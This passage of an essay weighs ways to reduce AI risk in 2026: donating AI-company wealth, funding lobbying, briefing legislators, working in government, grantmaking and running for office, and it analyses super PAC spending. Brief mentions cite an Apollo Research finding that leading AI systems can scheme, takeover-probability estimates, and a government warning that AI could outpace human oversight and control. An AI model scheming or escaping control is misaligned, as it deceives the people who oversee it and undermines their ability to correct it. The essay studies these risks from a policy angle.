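The table also assumes that every pound is equally useful, which is doubtful when so much money may be coming. Jeff Kaufman, the engineer who left Google for pandemic monitoring, thinks donations made before the Anthropic money arrives are worth more than later ones. Suppose other donors will give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and you have $200,000 to give, either all now or half each year. The second $100,000 would raise this year's budget by about 9%, but next year's by only 1%. If each 1% increase does the same amount of good, giving it now does about nine times as much.

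That argument works for someone with savings in a bank, but it is weaker for an AI company employee, whose shares may grow in value while she waits. Anthropic's valuation rose about 24-fold between the 2025 buyback and the listing, although each old share gained less than that because the company issued new ones. Few charities could have turned an early gift into 24 times as much good. But she couldn't have known the price would rise, and a charity can't hire anyone with shares she hasn't sold.

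Coefficient says that staff time is the main thing that stops it from doing more, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, which suggests that money is no longer its tightest limit. Berger's March letter is somewhat more favourable to donors. In it, he names funding and talent as the main bottlenecks in technical AI safety, and says funding still falls well short of the opportunities across all of Coefficient's causes. These statements are compatible if good projects exist but somebody has to find, check and sometimes help create each one. In that case, a donor who does some of this work herself adds more than one who only gives money to the same well-known groups.

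### The shortage of money for lobbying

Most of the new money is going to research and training, and some donor advisers think political work is still badly underfunded. This is partly because of the law. In the United States, donors can deduct gifts to a 501(c)(3) nonprofit from their taxable income, but the group can do only limited lobbying and can't campaign in elections. A 501(c)(4) can lobby freely and do some campaigning, but its donors get no deduction. The AI industry spent over $100 million on lobbying the federal government in 2025, while the Center for AI Safety's 501(c)(4), one of the main safety groups in Washington, spent $310,000.

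Large institutions can't easily close this gap. Most private foundations, company matching schemes and donor-advised funds (accounts from which people direct money to charities) either can't give to a 501(c)(4) or rarely do. Anthropic has ruled out using any shares in its Public Benefit Fund for lobbying or political giving. Coefficient has more freedom. In August 2024 it gave $3 million to Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies Congress. But critics think it avoids more confrontational groups to protect its reputation.

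An individual has fewer constraints and can calculate what losing the deduction would cost her. Suppose she earns $5 million in a year and gives $1 million to a research charity. Under the rules that began in 2026, she can't deduct the first 0.5% of her income, which is $25,000. Deducting the other $975,000 at 35% saves her $341,250, so the gift costs her $658,750. For the same cost, she could give $658,750 to a lobbying group. Lobbying is the better choice if a dollar does at least 1.5 times as much good there as at the charity.

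An employer's match strengthens the case for giving to charities rather than lobbying. If a donor's company adds three dollars for every dollar she gives to a charity and nothing for lobbying, her $1 million becomes $4 million, and lobbying has to do about six times as much good per dollar to compete. This calculation leaves out capital gains tax, which matters for gifts of shares. Many of the newly rich donors have this kind of match, so the people with the most to give also have the strongest reason to give it to charities.

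The spending gap has narrowed a little. In 2026, Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, which advocates AI safeguards and backs candidates who support them, and super PACs now spend large sums on both sides. But Anthropic is a company with a direct interest in the rules. The gap also doesn't prove that another dollar would help, because much lobbying happens in private and donors struggle to tell who is good at it.

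### Is political will scarcer than money?

A related argument is that research money is no longer the main problem, because governments and companies don't use what researchers have already found. SaferAI, a group that rates AI companies' safety practices, gave its highest score, 35%, to Anthropic. A company that adopted every good practice already in use somewhere in the industry would score 59%, so by this measure companies could make a lot of progress without new discoveries. However, 59% is still far from a full score, which suggests that there is also plenty left to invent.

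Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, has tried to estimate how much political will affects the risk of an AI takeover. He puts the chance of a takeover at about 45% if the world tries roughly as hard to prevent one as it does now, and at about 19% under a strong international agreement that slows AI development. The figures are only his judgement, but if the true difference is even a fraction of 26 percentage points, few research grants could reduce the risk as much. Yet by mid-2026 only about 40 members of Congress, or 7%, had publicly discussed human-level AI or the loss of control over it.

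Funders describe a different shortage. Coefficient says it needs staff and founders, and doesn't mention sympathetic politicians. But a grantmaker with a large research budget will notice a lack of research projects to fund, and has less reason to notice that legislators aren't reading the results. What funders say they lack is therefore weak evidence of what would reduce the risk most.

The evidence on whether money can produce political will is mixed. One employee of the campaign group ControlAI, working alone on the Canadian parliament, got a cross-party group of MPs to sign a public statement on superintelligence, and parliamentary hearings followed. That is a lot for one salary, although we can't tell what would have happened without him. Persuading the public is harder. The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla found that a ten-minute doorstep conversation, one of the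 best methods known, moved attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations.

Political will also seems to be scarce partly because few donors fund advocacy. The Center for AI Policy estimated in 2025 that US AI governance had about 200 full-time researchers and 56 full-time advocates. The center was one of the few groups lobbying in Washington on these risks, and it couldn't get enough funding. So a donor's money could be useful even if research already has enough. But if a treaty matters far more than research, the case for being a donor weakens relative to the case for being a politician, because a donor can only fund people to lobby the legislators who vote on it.

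### Relying on a few fortunes

A charity with one rich supporter depends on that person's wealth and honesty. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was the best-known example of earning to give. In 2022 the FTX Foundation's Future Fund promised grants to many groups connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with each dollar. FTX collapsed that November, and groups that had counted on the promises never got the money. Some that had already received grants faced demands to return them, because a bankrupt company's creditors can often recover gifts it made when it couldn't pay its debts. A court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud.

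Kaufman expects Anthropic's money to be safer from clawbacks, because the company sells a real product and an employee who sells her shares owns the proceeds. He doesn't think anyone could take back her donations even if the whole industry later crashed. But a crash could still prevent donations she hasn't yet made. Stan made a similar point in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026), two months before the listing, when much of the expected money depended on Anthropic and OpenAI going public.

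The danger is that many donors would lose money at once. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, another major funder of AI safety, have much of their wealth in AI, as do OpenAI's foundation and the employees of AI companies. Chen asked several people how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One replied that Claude had estimated 10%, but that their own guess would have been higher. Such a fall from the listing price would cut the founders' pledge from $112 billion to about $22 billion. That is still more than twice what Coefficient has directed to all its causes since 2014, so the movement would probably survive, though a laboratory that had just doubled its staff might not.

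One commenter suggested that a crash might matter less than it seems, because money for AI safety would be less useful if AI had stalled. That is some reassurance if slower progress causes the crash, but not if a government shuts down one company in favour of another, which Chen also considers possible. In that case the risk would remain and the donors would have less money. Public budgets grow slowly, but they don't usually fall by 80% when a single industry's share prices do.

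### Money from the companies under scrutiny

Some AI safety organisations exist to check what AI companies do, so it is awkward for them to take money from people who own shares in those companies. Anthropic's safety policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. Yet Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the latest version of that policy, has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for the kinds of nonprofit that might do these reviews. Karnofsky also co-founded Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

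Transformer found that safety groups have very different policies on money from AI companies and their staff. METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, refuses money from AI companies and their executives, and has turned down other donations to protect its reputation for impartiality. Epoch accepts money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and MIRI had no published policy on gifts from the companies' staff. Transformer disclosed that its own main funder is Coefficient, so its reporting on this issue also depends on one of the donors involved.

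The Center for AI Safety makes a stronger accusation in *AISN #86*, a newsletter published after the listing. It argued that researchers avoid criticising Anthropic for fear of losing grants or jobs, and described the company's leadership as "roughly" the sole funder of the field. That goes too far. The largest funder is Coefficient, and although Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, he doesn't run the company. He and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't personally profit. The Center for AI Safety also organised a statement against Anthropic that more than 1,000 people signed, so criticism is possible. But people who stay quiet for fear of losing money leave little evidence, and the founders' pledge increases the amount they could lose.

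Donors' AI shares may also affect which groups get funded. Karnofsky favours work that helps companies reduce risks without slowing them down. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. Coefficient may think her campaign won't work. But whatever the reason, if donors with AI shares neglect groups that want to stop AI development, someone with no stake in the industry can do unusually well by funding them. A group like METR may also welcome the professional's £50,000, though it would have to refuse a much larger gift from an AI executive.

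### Who should set the priorities

The speed that makes donors useful also makes some people uneasy. Two people at a foundation can commit millions of dollars to a problem that no electorate has asked them to solve. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society", and argues that rich people have an obligation to help fix it. Giving money away reduces a rich person's fortune but leaves them in charge of how the money is used. When Anthropic announced its fund, Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* noted that the company hadn't settled who would choose the beneficiaries or how open the process would be. Phil Buchanan, who runs the Center for Effective Philanthropy, warned Anthropic against the "arrogance" of earlier technology donors who assumed that success in business had made them wise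 about charity.

Donors can argue that democracies neglect these risks because most of the people who would lose out from extinction haven't been born and can't vote. Voters in 2028 also give a politician little credit for reducing a small chance of disaster in 2050. Someone has to fund the early research, and a grant doesn't force anybody to do anything. If the researchers conclude that companies should have to test their systems, elected politicians still decide whether to require it.

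This defence works well for research grants but is less convincing for political spending, where donors try to change what elected politicians decide. So the objection is strongest where extra money may currently do the most good. Donors who fund lobbying can reply that the AI industry already spends far more, and that leaving lobbying to the industry wouldn't make the outcome more democratic. That is a reason to tolerate their spending under the present rules, but it doesn't show that rich people on either side should have this much influence.

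Taxpayers can also object that they help fund charitable gifts without any say in who receives them. In the earlier example, the donor gave $1 million to a research charity and the government lost $341,250 in tax, so the public paid for about a third of the grant. Coefficient accepts part of this criticism. It has admitted that its share of AI safety funding is too large for it to catch all its own mistakes, and has asked other donors to correct its blind spots. More donors would make the field less dependent on one organisation's opinions, although most of the likely donors made their money in the same industry.

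## The case for working on the problem or advising those in power

Donors and politicians are both short of expert help. Coefficient has more promising AI safety projects than people to work on them, and a British MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom mainly handle constituents' problems. García Martínez (2025), who briefs parliamentarians for the campaign group ControlAI, describes the result in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*: 80% to 85% of those she met were only somewhat familiar with AI. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" Someone who can fill one of these gaps may do more good than a typical donor or backbencher, without being rich or holding office.

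### Influencing officials instead of replacing them

Carrick Flynn, a researcher heavily backed by effective altruist donors, lost a congressional primary in 2022. Afterward, a member of the movement argued that it should stop trying to win seats. Only about 3% of effective altruists identified as right-wing, and almost all effective altruists lived in districts where only a Democrat could win. Anyone they elected would therefore join the Democrats and vote on every bill, including the many that have nothing to do with pandemics or AI. The movement would become a small faction of one party and find it harder to work with the other.

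That would be a serious loss, because one party can rarely pass a controversial law alone. Between 2000 and 2022, Democrats held the House, the Senate and the presidency together for only four years, and they had enough senators to overcome a filibuster in only one of those. Republicans might also repeal reforms they associated with Democrats.

Running for office also gives rivals a reason to look for something unpopular about the movement behind a candidate, and their attacks could hurt researchers and advisers who aren't running. And candidates have to talk about what voters care about. In Pew's surveys at the time, at most 1% of Americans named advances in technology as the country's most important problem, so an AI expert who ran for Congress would have spent most of the campaign on other subjects.

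The alternative is to influence people already in office. One argument for this comes from the economist Robin Hanson, who advises people to "pull policy ropes sideways". Most political debate is a tug-of-war over a few familiar issues, such as tax and abortion, with large teams at both ends of the rope. One more person on either team hardly moves it. But policy could change in thousands of other ways, and someone who pulls the rope sideways meets little resistance because nobody is pulling the other way. For example, requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to check orders for dangerous pathogens doesn't obviously help either party.

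This argument is against a movement funding many candidates, and it does not rule out individuals running for office or working on campaigns. It is also specific to the United States, and the case for seeking office may be stronger in countries with different party systems.

One reply is that an issue can become partisan whether or not its supporters run for office. AI was a fairly obscure subject in Congress in 2022. According to García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by the 2026 midterms technology companies and investors were putting up to $200 million into two super PACs to unseat politicians they thought too unfriendly to AI. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* described Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban as unlikely to get far because it ran against the Republican agenda. An adviser who stays out of elections may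 still keep some Republican friends, but she can no longer expect to work unopposed.

Hanson's advice still seems to work in Britain. García Martínez expected her meetings with Labour and Conservative politicians to feel quite different, but found that a politician's background, and sometimes seniority, mattered more than party.

Another reply, close to Kuperman's, is that officials may agree with an adviser and still do nothing unless they fear losing votes. British climate law gives this some support. In 2005 Friends of the Earth began a campaign called the Big Ask, and about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs. The government announced a climate bill 18 months later, and it became law in 2008. But the campaign created that pressure without running candidates, so the example supports organising voters more than seeking office.

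### Two attempts to persuade British politicians

Around 2014, the Oxford group that included Toby Ord drew up hundreds of policy ideas and held more than a dozen meetings with British policymakers. The policymakers set aside the overwhelming majority of the ideas without further investigation. Many would have cost the government money. Others were politically difficult, such as shelters against global catastrophes, which sounded too weird, and more immigration, which was too unpopular.

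The group examined two proposals more closely and judged both premature. One was an international panel on biotechnology risks, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Steve Stedman, a former UN official, had already asked more than 50 experts about the idea, found nobody senior willing to champion it, and returned the rest of his funding. Climate scientists had reached a consensus before their panel existed, but biologists still disagreed about which experiments were too dangerous. Biologists also had less to gain, since warning about their own field might lead to restrictions on their research.

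The other proposal was a parliamentary committee inquiry into extreme technological risks. These committees mostly summarise what witnesses tell them, and there was too little research for witnesses to recommend much. The group got a report on the subject to senior civil servants and politicians, and the government's chief scientist invited it to write a chapter on existential risk for his annual report. It found access easier than expected, but it had few proposals that a minister could adopt.

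ControlAI started a decade later with no contacts in Parliament and a much simpler request. Its advisers emailed politicians, followed up persistently, and offered a briefing of about 45 minutes. They asked each politician to sign a statement that cites experts' warnings of extinction, describes superintelligent AI as a threat to national security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. Staffers and MPs had warned that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

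By May 2025, García Martínez had briefed over 70 parliamentarians, and one in three of those she asked had signed. By February 2026 she had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 of them to parliamentarians in person and the rest to their staff. The first ten signatures were the hardest to get. After 40 or 50, supporters began introducing their colleagues, and the campaign grew faster.

By 5 May 2026, 125 politicians had signed: 93 at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. These figures come from lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, which compares the campaign with eight others and ranks it among the fastest and most efficient. lgonza and a co-author disclose as a conflict of interest that they belong to a community that some ControlAI staff founded.

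ControlAI compares less well if we count only MPs. It signed up about 46 of them in 16 months, or 35 a year. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, gained the support of 192 in about five and a half years, which is also 35 a year. The People's Pledge, a campaign for a referendum on EU membership, got 87 in its first year. But those two campaigns worked on subjects that MPs already knew well, and ControlAI had only about three people briefing British politicians. Counting all signatories, not just MPs, it gained roughly 31 signatures per adviser per year.

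Signatures have led to a lot of parliamentary activity. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026. In March, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres in an emergency. ControlAI says it worked with him on this (*UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*). In September, Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, which ControlAI had drafted. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill. In November, Ben Lake, a Welsh MP who had signed the statement, led a debate on regulating advanced AI. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) describes it as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber.

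None of this had changed the law by the end of November. The government opposed Sobel's ban, and bills from individual MPs very rarely pass without its support. ControlAI had mostly reached politicians with little power to change the government's position. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, ministers held at least 530 meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. On Christiano's assumptions, a Cabinet minister has more than twenty times a backbencher's influence, so the industry was meeting the politicians with the most influence.

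### Who would have done the job otherwise

ControlAI's adviser, like the legislator with a rival, deserves credit only for what her replacement wouldn't have achieved. In the case of jobs, this discount is called replaceability. Suppose a new employee would do £100,000 worth of good a year and the runner-up would do £80,000 worth. By taking the job, the new employee adds £20,000 a year, plus whatever good the runner-up does elsewhere. If the runner-up takes a post at another safety organisation, they may displace someone else, and the chain continues until somebody leaves the field or fills a post that would have stayed empty.

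If the employer had no acceptable runner-up, she adds the full £100,000. Replaceability therefore matters least where few qualified people apply. An employer might receive hundreds of applications and find only one person it wants to hire, so the number of applications can be misleading. MATS, an AI safety training programme, admits only 4% to 7% of applicants. Many people want to work in AI safety, yet funders still complain of a shortage. Both can be true if few applicants are ready for the most demanding jobs.

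It can also be hard to fill a job with someone who cares about the right problem. An MP advertising for a parliamentary assistant might get about 200 applications, perhaps 30 of them strong. The MP will get a competent assistant whoever applies, but few of the 30 strong applicants would spend their spare time on engineered pandemics.

### Working for a legislator

Legislators can't read every bill or meet everyone who wants to see them, so they rely on staff to tell them what matters. Christians for Impact's *Should you be a Christian Congressional Staffer?*, which draws heavily on 80,000 Hours' career advice, quotes Senator Ted Kennedy's estimate that staff do 95% of the "nitty-gritty work" of drafting bills and negotiating their final form. 80,000 Hours' *Congressional staffing* recommends the job and suggests it may be the best way for someone well suited to it to have a social impact.

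Kennedy's figure describes who does the work rather than who makes the decisions. A senator who firmly opposes AI regulation won't support it just because an aide has drafted a good bill. The aide has more influence when the senator has no settled view, which is still common on AI. Political scientists disagree about whether staff mainly carry out their employers' wishes or start legislation themselves. 80,000 Hours based its advice on conversations with a current staffer, a former intern and two senior federal employees, a small group for such a strong recommendation.

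For a rough estimate, we can return to the British backbencher who puts a tenth of her influence into AI safety and moves £350,000 a year to one named organisation. If a fifth of that happens only because of her aide's advice, the aide moves £70,000 a year. That is more than the £50,000 the well-paid professional gives away, though the aide earns a much lower salary. If the backbencher instead pursues a broad and popular aim, such as better pandemic planning, the aide's share is £700,000 on Christiano's figures. But the fifth is only a guess, and an aide whose employer has no interest in the subject may move nothing.

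High turnover among congressional staff gives a newcomer a chance to become influential quickly. An older survey in the *Congressional Capacity Brief* put the average stay on Capitol Hill at 3.1 years, and 43% of staff planned to leave before the end of the two-year Congress then in session. Roll Call (2026) reports that better pay in the private sector still draws staff away, and quotes a researcher who thinks lobbyists gain influence when an office loses experienced staff. An aide who understands AI and stays for six years could be the person her colleagues ask before they ask a lobbyist. But she would have to join a party, work long hours, and help with some policies she may dislike.

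She should also choose her employer carefully. One British parliamentary researcher had worked for an MP for a week when the MP became a minister. Civil servants then did the policy work, and the researcher had very little to do for the rest of the year. An ambitious backbencher with no department may need an aide more than a minister does.

### Working inside government

Civil servants write the advice that ministers read, and often decide how a law works in practice. Frances Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide is an old example. A recent one is the letter that the directors of the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced AI systems, sent the Prime Minister at the end of November 2026. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) warned that AI's abilities could grow faster than anyone's ability to oversee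 and control them, though the institute was "highly uncertain" about this. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* also quotes the institute's view that there is "no reliable evidence" that present safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

Burnham read the main conclusion to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to seek an international agreement when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. The institute will publish proposals for international standards and offer its expertise to other governments.

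That is more attention from a head of government than most donors or backbenchers will ever get. But Burnham had more than the letter to consider. A cyberattack, which he believed was AI-assisted, had just forced the work and pensions department to take services offline, and he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days before. The MPs and peers who wrote to him in September had also asked him to use the G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement, and Lake planned to repeat the request in his debate. ControlAI and the institute can both claim some of the credit, but we can't tell how much each deserves.

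Expert advice probably matters most when ministers haven't made up their minds. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government that wanted to lead on regulation but was struggling to agree how far the rules should go. Officials in Washington have a harder job. According to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, the American equivalent of Britain's AI institute has a budget of about $10 million a year, an eighth of the British one's. Civil servants can explain the dangers to President Trump but can't choose his successor, and he has said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

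### Doing the research

Safety researchers can reduce risk directly by finding a method that makes AI systems safer, if AI companies use it. They can also produce evidence that changes what politicians believe. When García Martínez briefs parliamentarians, she shows them a 2024 experiment by Apollo Research, a safety organisation, which found that leading AI systems were capable of scheming. She also shows them a 2023 statement on extinction risk signed by AI scientists including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The Oxford group had no comparable evidence or expert agreement when it met policymakers in about 2014, which weakened its proposals.

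However, most research papers never reach a politician. García Martínez thinks that, at some point, spending months on a small detail does less good than talking to the people who can act on what researchers already know. As an advocate, she might be expected to think so, but her view fits the evidence that companies don't yet use many of the available safety practices.

In 2017 and 2018, 80,000 Hours asked leaders of effective altruist organisations how much money would compensate them for losing a typical recent hire for three years. For senior staff, they commonly gave figures in the millions of dollars. A senior employee valued at $1 million would be worth as much to the organisation as a donor who gave $333,000 a year over those three years, about five times what the well-paid professional gives.

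These surveys are old and were never strong evidence. They covered only a few organisations and many kinds of staff, not just safety researchers. The leaders who responded didn't have to pay the sums they named. They were also valuing people who had already been hired and done well, so their answers are weak evidence of the next applicant's value. A similar survey today might produce even higher figures, since there is much more money available to hire a limited number of experienced people. But that could simply mean that each dollar had become less useful to the organisations, not that the staff had become better.

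### Choosing the grants

Grantmakers decide which of these researchers and campaigners get paid. A former Coefficient grantmaker guessed in March 2026 that 30 to 60 people worldwide were investigating and recommending AI safety grants full-time. If they direct $1 billion in a year, each is responsible for an average of about $17 million to $33 million. A grantmaker who directs $20 million (about £15.4 million) moves the same amount as 44 backbenchers who each steer £350,000 to a named organisation.

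Her real impact is much smaller, because the money would usually have gone to something useful without her. If her judgement makes $20 million do 5% more good, she has added the equivalent of a $1 million donation, which is still far more than most people could give. Besides choosing between applications, she can, for instance, find a founder for an organisation that doesn't exist yet or persuade an applicant to attempt something bigger.

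The former grantmaker says Coefficient regularly rejected or delayed proposals that looked good enough to fund because it had too few staff to examine them. It also paused an open call for AI governance proposals, partly to give staff more time to seek out projects. In those cases, another competent grantmaker would fund projects that would otherwise have waited or gone unfunded, so replaceability is a weaker objection here than for a parliamentary assistant. However, the estimate of 30 to 60 people took only 20 minutes and comes from someone who was encouraging others to apply and was about to join another funder.

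A grantmaker's power also depends on the donor whose money she directs. Some donors refuse to support work that their own staff would like to fund. If a grantmaker who directs $20 million can't change her donor's mind, the professional with £50,000 of her own may be able to help a group that the grantmaker can't.

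## The chances of winning office, and what money does to them

People who worry about existential risk have also run for office themselves and paid for other people's campaigns. Among the candidates they supported for the US House of Representatives, Carrick Flynn lost badly in Oregon in 2022, Alex Bores lost narrowly in Manhattan in June 2026, and Scott Wiener won in San Francisco that November.

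### Three campaigns and one winner

Flynn had researched AI and pandemic policy at Oxford and at a Washington think tank, and had never held elected office. He ran in a new Oregon district with no incumbent. Sam Bankman-Fried funded a super PAC that spent more than $10 million supporting him. (A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but can't give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them.) Few House primaries had ever attracted so much money, yet Flynn got only about half as many votes as the winner, state legislator Andrea Salinas. One critic later looked for cases of a voter or journalist asking Flynn about effective altruist causes, and found none.

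Bores, a state assemblyman since 2023, was the lead sponsor of New York's AI safety law. Democrats outnumber Republicans by more than six to one in the district he ran in, so the Democratic primary effectively chose the new member. Micah Lasher won with 39% of the vote to Bores's 35%. Lasher had worked for Jerry Nadler, the retiring member, and had run policy for Governor Kathy Hochul, and both endorsed him.

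Wiener had spent 16 years in elected office, first on San Francisco's Board of Supervisors and then in the state senate, where he wrote SB 1047. He had written more than 100 laws, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat*. Nancy Pelosi, who was giving up the seat, endorsed his rival Connie Chan, as did California's main labour federation and a large teachers' union. The state and local Democratic parties and some wealthy technology leaders supported Wiener. The Anthropic-backed super PAC network Public First sent $3 million to a committee supporting him, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

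| | Flynn | Bores | Wiener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in elected office | None | Over 3 years | 16 years |
| Retiring member's choice | No incumbent | Lasher | Chan |
| Outside money in support | Over $10 million | Over $19 million | At least $3 million |
| Result | Lost with half the winner's votes | Lost by 4 points | Won |

Experience fits these results better than money does, but three campaigns are too few to prove much. One win in three would be consistent with a true success rate from about 1% to 91%, even if these were a random sample of similar campaigns. They aren't, because people remember them for their unusual funding or their connection to AI. Donors may also have spent the most where their candidate was weakest.

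Time in office can't explain Lasher's win, since he joined the state assembly two years after Bores. His local roots might explain it, because he had worked in New York politics since he was 16. The evidence on endorsements is mixed. The candidate Nadler endorsed won, but the one Pelosi endorsed lost. Politicians also often endorse people who already look likely to win, so a win may not show that the endorsement helped.

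Both seats also rarely came open. Nadler had served for more than 30 years and Pelosi for nearly 40, and few challengers beat an incumbent. An ambitious candidate in either district could have waited most of a career for a vacancy.

### Who paid for the Manhattan race

News reports put the outside money in the Manhattan race between $20 million and $39 million, mostly because they counted different groups. Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* has the most detailed breakdown.

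| Spender | Aim | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy PAC, part of Public First | Elect Bores | Over $13 million |
| You Can Push Back, funded by the crypto executive Chris Larsen | Elect Bores | $3.3 million |
| DREAM NYC, funded by AI workers and people linked to effective altruism | Elect Bores | $2.5 million |
| Leading the Future, funded by AI investors and OpenAI's president | Defeat Bores | Over $8 million |
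| Michael Bloomberg's super PAC | Elect Lasher | $10 million |

Everyone except Bloomberg spent about $27 million, the total in Rogelberg (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. Bloomberg's spending brings it to $37 million. Campbell and Wuthmann (2026), in *Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic primary for Manhattan U.S. House seat*, found over $39 million in federal records, so other groups probably spent the remaining $2 million or so. Their figure of more than $20 million from AI executives' PACs makes sense if they counted only Public First and Leading the Future, which together spent about $21 million. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* also gives $13 million for Public First, but reports from November put it at $15 million, which may include spending that wasn't in the records by primary night.

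The two sides had almost equal money, with $19 million for Bores and about $18 million against him. Many accounts of the race put the second figure at $8 million because they leave out Bloomberg's money, which also helped to defeat Bores. Since the totals were so close, we can't learn much from the result about what happens when one candidate has far more money than the other. We can't learn much from the candidates' own fundraising either. By early June the lawyer George Conway had raised $6.6 million, compared with $3.7 million for Bores and $2.6 million for Lasher, but Conway didn't finish in the top three.

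Bores gained ground during the campaign. An April poll had him nine points behind Lasher. The May polls put the gap at four points or less, and some had Bores ahead. But these polls had margins of error of four or five points, and in several of them more than a quarter of voters were undecided.

On the prediction market Kalshi, Bores's chance of winning rose from 10% in November 2025, when Leading the Future entered the race, to 31% on the day before the vote. Lasher's rose too, from 61% to 68%, as traders lost faith in the other candidates. If we ignore everyone else, Bores's chance against Lasher rose from about 14% to 31%. Leading the Future's attacks on Bores may have helped him, since they made the race a national story, brought him a lot of favourable coverage, and prompted much of the spending in his favour.

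If the $19 million produced the whole 17-point gain, which is a generous assumption, it cost about $1.1 million per percentage point, or $112 million for each extra seat won. The spending could also only change whether Bores or Lasher held the seat, and Lasher also campaigned on AI safety. He supported a national moratorium on building data centres and said in his victory speech that he wouldn't take his cues from either AI company. If he does half as much about AI as Bores would have done, the cost of adding as much work on AI as Bores would have done in office doubles to $224 million. The $19 million could instead have funded 76 grants the size of the one that started MATS.

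### How the AI super PACs did in the midterms

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Leading the Future, unlike Public First, wants light national rules that override state laws. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives their results as of about two days after the vote.

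| Network | Spending | Candidates backed | Elected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | Over $63 million | 17 | 10 (59%) |
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 48 | 41 (85%), with two races uncalled |

These totals add up to $117 million, above the tracker's $79 million. They probably include spending on state races, such as Leading the Future's $2 million for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, as well as costs other than advertising for congressional candidates.

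Leading the Future's higher success rate doesn't mean that it spent its money better. It backed many candidates in safe seats, and supporting candidates who would win anyway raises a donor's success rate without changing any results. In Montana, a super PAC with money from OpenAI's president spent $877,000 on ads for a candidate who won his primary by 30 points. The loser told the Los Angeles Times, in *'I got crushed'* (2026), that he couldn't compete with that kind of money, but given the large margin, the winner might well have won without it.

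AI money did less well in contested races. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI and cryptocurrency industries "spent big and lost often" in the Illinois primaries in March. In the autumn, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline", in a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points. Most Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races also lost.

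The cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, opposed Sherrod Brown of Ohio twice. In 2024 it spent more than $40 million against Brown, then a senator, and he lost. Many people credited Fairshake, and Leading the Future seems to have copied the strategy when it attacked Bores. In 2026 Fairshake spent $64 million against Brown, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*, and he won. The political climate had changed much more than the spending. Voters usually punish the president's party in midterm elections, and in 2026 they were also angry about prices and a war with Iran.

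A super PAC can also help someone win and then fail to get the policy it wanted. Donalds endorsed state AI regulations that Leading the Future's funders oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the network's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. This is partly because the ads rarely mention AI. One ad for Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, called him a "MAGA warrior" who knew how to win, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Leaving AI out makes sense, since voters in one survey ranked it 29th out of 39 issues, but it gives the winner little reason to think that voters elected him to act on it.

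Super PACs may care more about frightening or encouraging other politicians than about any one seat. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future wanted legislators to know that it would target anyone who regulated AI without the industry's input, and that Public First wanted them to know they could count on its help. We can't measure this influence from election results, which don't count legislators who drop a bill because of what happened to Bores.

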